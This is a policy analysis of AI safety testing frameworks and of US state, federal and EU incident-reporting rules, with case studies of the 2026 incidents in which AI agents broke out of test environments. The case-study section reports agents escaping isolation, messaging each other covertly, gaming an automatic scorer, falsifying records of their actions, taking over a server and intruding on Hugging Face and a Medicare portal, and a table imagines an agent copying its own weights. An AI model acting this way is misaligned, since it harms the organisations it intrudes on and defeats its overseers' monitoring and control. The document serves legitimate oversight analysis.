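The American framework leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry U.S. officials. Axios reports that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

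Excluding open models could help or harm the companies that make them. Nolan reports that these companies would face fewer regulatory obstacles, but fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some don't know whether they could submit a model. Smaller developers face similar uncertainty. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer because they know too little about what they would be volunteering for.

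CAISI tests open-weight models after their weights are public, when it doesn't need anyone's permission. These tests work well for finding out what a model can do, but by then it is too late to stop the release. The EU's rules go further, because the AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties only if they don't pose systemic risk.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for governments to test. A test shortly before launch comes too late, because the company's staff may have been using the model for months. The EU's obligations mostly concern models that companies put on the market, and it is debatable how far they cover internal models. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but only with their developers' agreement.

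The American framework's limit on employees' access may be meant to address internal use. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could make only limited use of a model during the review. If so, the limit would apply to a nearly finished model for at most 30 days. It would also hinder a developer that relies on its newest model to write code and do research, giving it a reason not to take part. Regular inspections of internal use, whether or not a release is near, would address the problem more directly.

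### Making tests mandatory

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes that Congress make the American testing centre permanent, fund it properly and help it hire quickly. Once the centre has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would publish the findings and their response. Assessors certified by the centre would also periodically examine developers, including their internal use of highly capable models and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development.

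The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

The most detailed critique, Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), goes through OpenAI's document provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that the evaluation is closer to advisory than mandatory. A company that disagreed with a finding could launch anyway, and would then face bad publicity and possible liability. That might be enough for most harms, but paying damages after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

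Khan is also right that, with a deadline, the centre's capacity determines whether every model gets tested. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, so that the centre has 30 to evaluate each year. If each evaluation takes one team four weeks, two teams working all year could complete 26, and four models would reach the public untested. Developers could make this worse by releasing several models at once. Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension when it runs late, instead of automatically permitting release.

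OpenAI's reason for the deadline is fair, since an underfunded office could otherwise hold up a useful product indefinitely. An extension with a fixed end would meet most of that concern, but it would work only if the centre could hire staff. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year, and expects the main difficulties to be competing with companies' salaries and building classified computing facilities, since running tests is relatively cheap. Many suitable recruits would come from the developers, so the centre would need conflict-of-interest rules similar to those for private auditors.

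Khan also objects that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal system worked, neither would be in force in the meantime. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI wants the centre to develop the measures with developers, who would also supply much of the data. Khan warns that companies could then shape what counts as dangerous, and recommends that the methods be published and independently validated, and that the government write the final version. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry.

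Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a competing one for a system modelled on American aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would answer Khan's main complaint, but it would also make testers' mistakes more serious. A false alarm could keep a harmless model off the market, while under OpenAI's plan it would embarrass the company. A power to block therefore needs public standards and a quick appeal, neither of which was evident when the government acted against Anthropic in June.

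Congress has not adopted either approach. In July, Senator Mark Warner announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, according to his office (2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* reports, citing Warner's office, that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026).

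A single objection can defeat such a request, so the result doesn't show how a full vote would have gone. The bill was one of two on AI safety that Republican senators kept from fast-track passage that month, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

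Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have let the government block unsafe models, placed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. Those talks had stalled too by the end of September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

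## What must developers report, to whom and how fast?

A model may do something dangerous between scheduled government tests, and its developer will usually know first. California and the European Union already require developers to report some of these events, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may have no clear duty to publicly disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

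There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that none had emerged by July 2025, and itself counts both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. Most lawmakers have since chosen much narrower definitions.

### Three states with one definition

California acted first, in September 2025, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois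 Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports.

All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. It can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
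- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

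Under this definition, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would usually not have to report the theft until someone got hurt. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers has its own definition, which also covers stolen weights that lead to property damage.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models with some connection to the state | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
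| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
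| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

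The state fines apply only to developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it. The fines are also small for the leading companies. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is 0.002% of that amount.

The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which the California office must produce from 2027, the New York office from 2028 and the Illinois office from 2029. The summaries may contain little more than counts, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could easily identify the company.

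Illinois also requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can pay for the work. The audit covers the developer's published safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical incidents. It doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, but an auditor could find that the developer's procedures would miss one.

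### The European deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*), a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk.

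The safety chapter of the EU's code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns "undue delay" into deadlines:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights

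The deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, even indirectly. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that hasn't signed must still report without "undue delay", but it can argue about how long that is.

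Signatories also have to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the duty to report by not paying attention. The European Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission also wants developers to keep records continuously, because the evidence may have disappeared by the time they notice an incident.

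### Two bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text of 22 July, uses most of the states' definition but drops the words about death and bodily injury from two categories, so any unauthorised access to the weights or any loss of control would count. Once developers reasonably believed an incident had occurred, they would have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If there were an imminent risk to life, they would have 24 hours to tell the police.

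Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million. The fines would also apply to smaller frontier developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue developers that failed to send them.

The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, so that the government could hear about problems from someone other than the developer. The organisation would have continuing access to the developer's records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the findings first.

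Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Reportable events would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The department would decide which models the law covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Moran's office, also lists security breaches and dangerous capabilities, so a developer might have to report a capability that a model has not yet used.

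Neither bill has become law.

### One event under every definition

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a practice network. The agent escapes the network, enters a server belonging to another company and reads some files. The files aren't sensitive, the agent changes nothing, and nobody gets hurt. Events much like this happened in the summer of 2026.

The three state laws probably don't require the developer to report anything. The agent didn't touch any weights, and no catastrophic harm occurred. The developer may well have lost control of the model, but a loss of control must be reported only if it causes "death or bodily injury".

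The remaining possibility is deception. The agent deceived nobody if it used a connection that someone had left open, but if it disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitors, the exemption for evaluations might not help the company, because a hacking test is not usually designed to elicit deception of the developer. The behaviour would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The laws give no method for judging this, and the company makes the first judgement.

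In Europe, whether a developer must report a harmless break-in to a server depends on what counts as "serious". The Code lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days, and breaking into a server is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. But the Code adopts the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could therefore argue that a harmless intrusion isn't a serious incident. The Code's explicit mention of cyberattacks seems to me the better guide to what its drafters wanted, and a cautious company would report the intrusion.

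The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report within 72 hours, because loss of control would count even if nobody was injured. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though, so a developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the agent down at any moment. Moran's bill also seems likely to cover the event, depending on which thresholds the Commerce Department chose.

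More general American laws would probably not apply. Merken and Scarcella note that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This incident probably isn't. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches of certain personal information, but the files contained no such information. These rules could also apply to the company whose server the agent entered, if it found out.

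Small changes to the event would alter the answers:

| What else happens | State laws | EU Code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably no report | Arguably 5 days | Probably 72 hours |
| The agent falsifies its logs to hide from its developer | A report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably 5 days | Probably 72 hours |
| The agent copies its own weights to the other server | No report unless someone gets hurt or the agent used deception as above | 5 days | 72 hours |
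| The agent destroys data worth $200 million | Probably no report, as the damage is below $1 billion | 5 days | Probably 72 hours |
| The agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and irreversible | 72 hours |

The third row is the hardest to defend, because a model that has copied its weights to a machine outside its developer's control may be impossible to recall, and officials would want to know before it hurt anyone.

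### Should near misses count?

If developers must report an AI agent's escape only after it injures someone, officials have little chance to prevent injuries. Suppose one escape in a hundred injures someone. The chance that the first 50 escapes injure nobody is then about 60% (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), in which case officials would hear about none of them. Neither officials nor any single company could notice that agents from three companies had escaped by the same route.

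There are still good arguments for narrow definitions. If the law had required a report for each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged in its search for unauthorised access, the company would have sent millions of false alarms to an office that could not have read them. Officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. Describing harmless faults also takes up time that engineers could spend on dangerous ones.

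The Frontier Model Forum has an obvious interest in narrow definitions, but the risk of overload is real.

These objections are strongest against vague definitions. A rule covering "anything that could have led to harm" would be unworkable, since almost any software fault might qualify. A specific criterion such as "an agent entered another organisation's system without permission" is much easier to apply, and there are only dozens of known cases. A law could list a few such events and require developers to report them whether or not anyone was harmed. The FRONTIER Act does this well for stolen weights but less well for loss of control, which it leaves undefined.

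Another approach is to require reports of only the worst events. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reporting compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes adding reports from citizens, because each of the three types of reporting has limitations when used alone.

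Voluntary reports would be better than none, but companies have the least reason to volunteer the near misses that embarrass them most, so the data would make the industry look safer than it is. A compulsory quarterly count of near misses, sorted into a few categories, would take little work and be harder to distort. The EU Code already asks for individual or aggregate data on near misses, but only where they seem connected to a serious incident that the developer is reporting anyway.

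CSET also warns that state-by-state rules may produce data too inconsistent to combine. The three states use nearly the same definition, which reduces this risk but also means that all three will miss the same events.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer and colleagues to implementing SB 53. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. On this view, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy.

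This is a sensible way to regulate something that changes so fast, but it works only if regulators get the evidence. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. They also say that early choices, including how to sort that information, will affect how the state manages risk for years. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which must sort the information, and another has joined Anthropic, which must send the reports.

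SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The first European report must also cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and what the developer has done or plans to do in response. An official who reads a Californian report may not learn whether another company's model could do the same thing.

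The narrow definition of an incident will be harder to fix than the form. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a "critical safety incident". New York has more room to adjust because its new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including what developers must provide after an incident.

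### Early notice or complete facts

A short deadline helps officials warn others in time, but the developer will know less when it writes the report. How a rule defines the start of the deadline can matter as much as the number of days it allows. Suppose a model causes a death. On day 1 the developer notices strange activity, on day 4 it finds logs that give it good reason to believe its model was responsible, and on day 12 an investigation confirms it.

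The report is due on day 7 in Illinois, three days after the reasonable belief, and on day 14 under the EU Code. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on day 19 if the logs count as discovery, and on day 27 if only the confirmation does. New York's text allows 72 hours from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, and the more natural reading is that the report is due on day 7. A company might claim that it can wait for the determination and report on day 15, but then the words about reasonable belief would serve almost no purpose.

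The conflict between speed and completeness is mostly avoidable, because a developer can report twice. The Code requires an initial report with the basic facts, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. The three states let developers amend their reports but don't require it. New York and Illinois will therefore get early, incomplete reports with no guarantee of a fuller one, which seems to me a worse flaw than California's slower deadline.

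Filing several reports about one incident, or sending them to several offices, adds to a company's costs. From January, a developer whose model causes a death may have to notify two offices in Illinois, one each in California and New York, and the AI Office in Brussels. If an equivalent or stricter federal rule is adopted, agencies in all three states may accept compliance with it instead. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

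### Training, tests and internal use

All the state laws' reporting rules also cover models that the public cannot use. Each reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a company keeps its best models for internal use, these summaries may be more informative than its incident reports.

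The rules are less clear about models that are still being trained. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, but a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model misbehaves a third of the way through its training, the company could argue that the model isn't a frontier model yet. The EU Code partly avoids this problem by covering serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

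Evaluations need some exemption from reporting. Testers deliberately provoke deception to find out whether a model is capable of it, and a law that made every successful test reportable would discourage testing. The exemption should cover only what happens inside the test environment. If an agent enters or harms a system whose owner never agreed to take part, it doesn't matter to the owner that the developer was running an experiment. The states' exemption is suitably narrow because it covers only deception, but their injury requirement still excludes most cases in which an agent escapes the test environment.

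### Open models and ordinary agents

All these rules place the duty to report on whoever trained a very large model. Matias and Zhang (*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026) argue that this approach misses much of the danger. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it often has nothing to report. The companies that host the model, build an agent from it or use that agent may see the incident, but the state laws don't require them to report it.

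Smaller models can also be dangerous. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The demonstration isn't evidence that such worms are circulating, but it shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a poor guide to which models can cause an incident. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

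Matias and Zhang want the law to consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and to spread reporting duties across the whole supply chain. They seem to describe an earlier version of the RAISE Act, since they mention regular audits and conditions for withholding a model, neither of which is in the final text. But their criticism of the compute threshold also applies to the final text.

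A compute threshold has the practical advantage that a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it. Autonomy is much harder to measure, and a reporting duty on everyone who runs an agent would apply to thousands of small firms without a safety team or a lawyer. It would also worsen the overload problem.

It would be more practical to extend the duty only for severe events. A hospital or a small software company could reasonably be required to report a death or a major intrusion involving an AI agent on a short form, without having to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Under the existing laws, members of the public can already voluntarily report critical incidents to all three states, although officials only "may" review those reports, whereas they must review developers' reports. The EU Code calls for signatories to help users and companies that build on their models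 to report serious incidents, either to the developer or directly to the authorities.

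## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about reporting in practice?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during training or testing. These break-ins were an early trial of the new reporting rules, which contributed very little. The public learned of the break-ins from victims, developers, testers and journalists. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no such event has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share.

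### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. The company knew that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which said in a technical report on 26 August that it had been measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unusually persistent research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took some internal data and copied four private code repositories.

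OpenAI had at least three earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up among themselves, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and closed the routes it knew about. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

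OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the damage. The software industry has long had a routine for reporting flaws, which probably explains the speed. OpenAI had no equally clear routine for misbehaving agents. Its report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating with each other. OpenAI also acknowledges in the report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

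OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure prompted a new investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

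OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the evaluation ran without them. Turning off safeguards that block a model makes sense in a test of ability, but a monitor that only alerts staff could have stayed on, because it would not stop the model from finishing the task.

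### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment.

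They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer.

This changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's July account, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. The difference affects what other developers should do, because hiding the answers more carefully would not help much if agents cheat because their tasks are impossible. A regulator that received only a quick first report would have had the wrong explanation.

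The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, about which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. These topics were out of scope:

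- the agents' activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure
- how well the safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced it
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another

As a result, the investigators did not assess the decision to let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI's report describes that decision but doesn't explain it in any detail. The decision is probably the most important part of the incident for anyone interested in reporting, and the public has only the company's account of it.

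OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified entries, because agents had been testing ways to disguise their actions from the scorer. Wijk and colleagues saw only small and obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and none recorded when each action took place. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

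### How governments responded

California officials said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is unsurprising, since nobody was killed or injured.

The deception category comes closest to covering it, because some agents falsified records of their own actions. But Wijk and colleagues found that whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. A determined official could argue that 700 agents jointly attacking a company shows the increase in catastrophic risk that the law also requires. But the falsified records became public only on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

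OpenAI notified the EU authorities, though it isn't clear that it had to, since the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes a break-in without serious harm. Fischer and Presta add that the European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents but isn't binding. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

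The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the EU AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and how the use of models is monitored. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

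Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, does too, and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Virkkunen's quoted remarks confirm only that the office has requested information, which is the first and mildest of its powers. Even so, being able to ask further questions gives a regulator an important advantage over one that can only receive a form.

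American officials used older and more general powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

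These officials could act only because the incident was already public, since officials can't use a subpoena to investigate an incident they don't know about.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case took place before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light two months after it. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

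OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began looking through its earlier runs because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), so it might not have found the break-in otherwise.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Staff saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

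The Australian government announced the breach around 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no sign that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

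It is reasonable to wait for complete facts before publishing a report, but not before telling a victim. To start protecting itself, the agency needed to know only which server the agent had entered, roughly when, and how to reach someone at OpenAI. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties. By then it had known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks, and it took another two weeks to send the email.

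### Gemini, Claude and the delays

Less is known about the other cases. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by its Claude models on 31 July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

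| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | First found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
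| Claude and three organisations | Unclear | By 31 July | Unclear | 31 July | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts |
| Gemini and three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months later | Unclear |

Only the first two cases have enough dates to show where the time went. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The public heard about two weeks after that, 97 days after the event. (Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from event to notice instead of 83, because it starts from the American date.)

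Detection therefore took longer than disclosure in both cases. Legal deadlines don't limit the time detection takes, because they start only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. If the Medicare break-in had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have required a report within 69 days of the event, and a 72-hour deadline within 57 days. Most of the delay would remain under either deadline. Faster detection depends on better monitoring and more frequent searches of old records.

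If detection instead means noticing that something was wrong, OpenAI detected the problem in the Hugging Face case quickly but didn't tell people who could have acted on it. Its monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in and 23 days before OpenAI warned Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises this failure to share information, and it is the more worrying failure because a better monitor won't fix it.

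### The incidents nobody has counted

The table includes only incidents that someone discovered and made public, so the average delays in any such table will be too low. For example, a break-in on 19 June could appear in a list compiled on 5 December only if it came to light within 169 days. If some incidents take a year to emerge, those from this summer are still missing.

There are probably many more incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, though not all of them would have been as serious as a break-in. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. Even a deliberate search can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts did.

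Victims can't be relied on to discover incidents that developers don't report. Hugging Face, a technology company, found the intruder before OpenAI did. But Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 83 days, until OpenAI's email arrived. Many organisations have weaker security than either.

The count is also an unfair way to compare companies. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the table partly because they searched a very large number of old runs and published what they found. A company that never searched would have a clean record. Ranking developers by known incidents therefore punishes those that searched most thoroughly and discourages others from searching.

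A regulator could estimate how many incidents have gone undetected with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams independently search the same transcripts. One finds ten incidents and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's incidents, so its eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams found 14, so they missed about six. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones.

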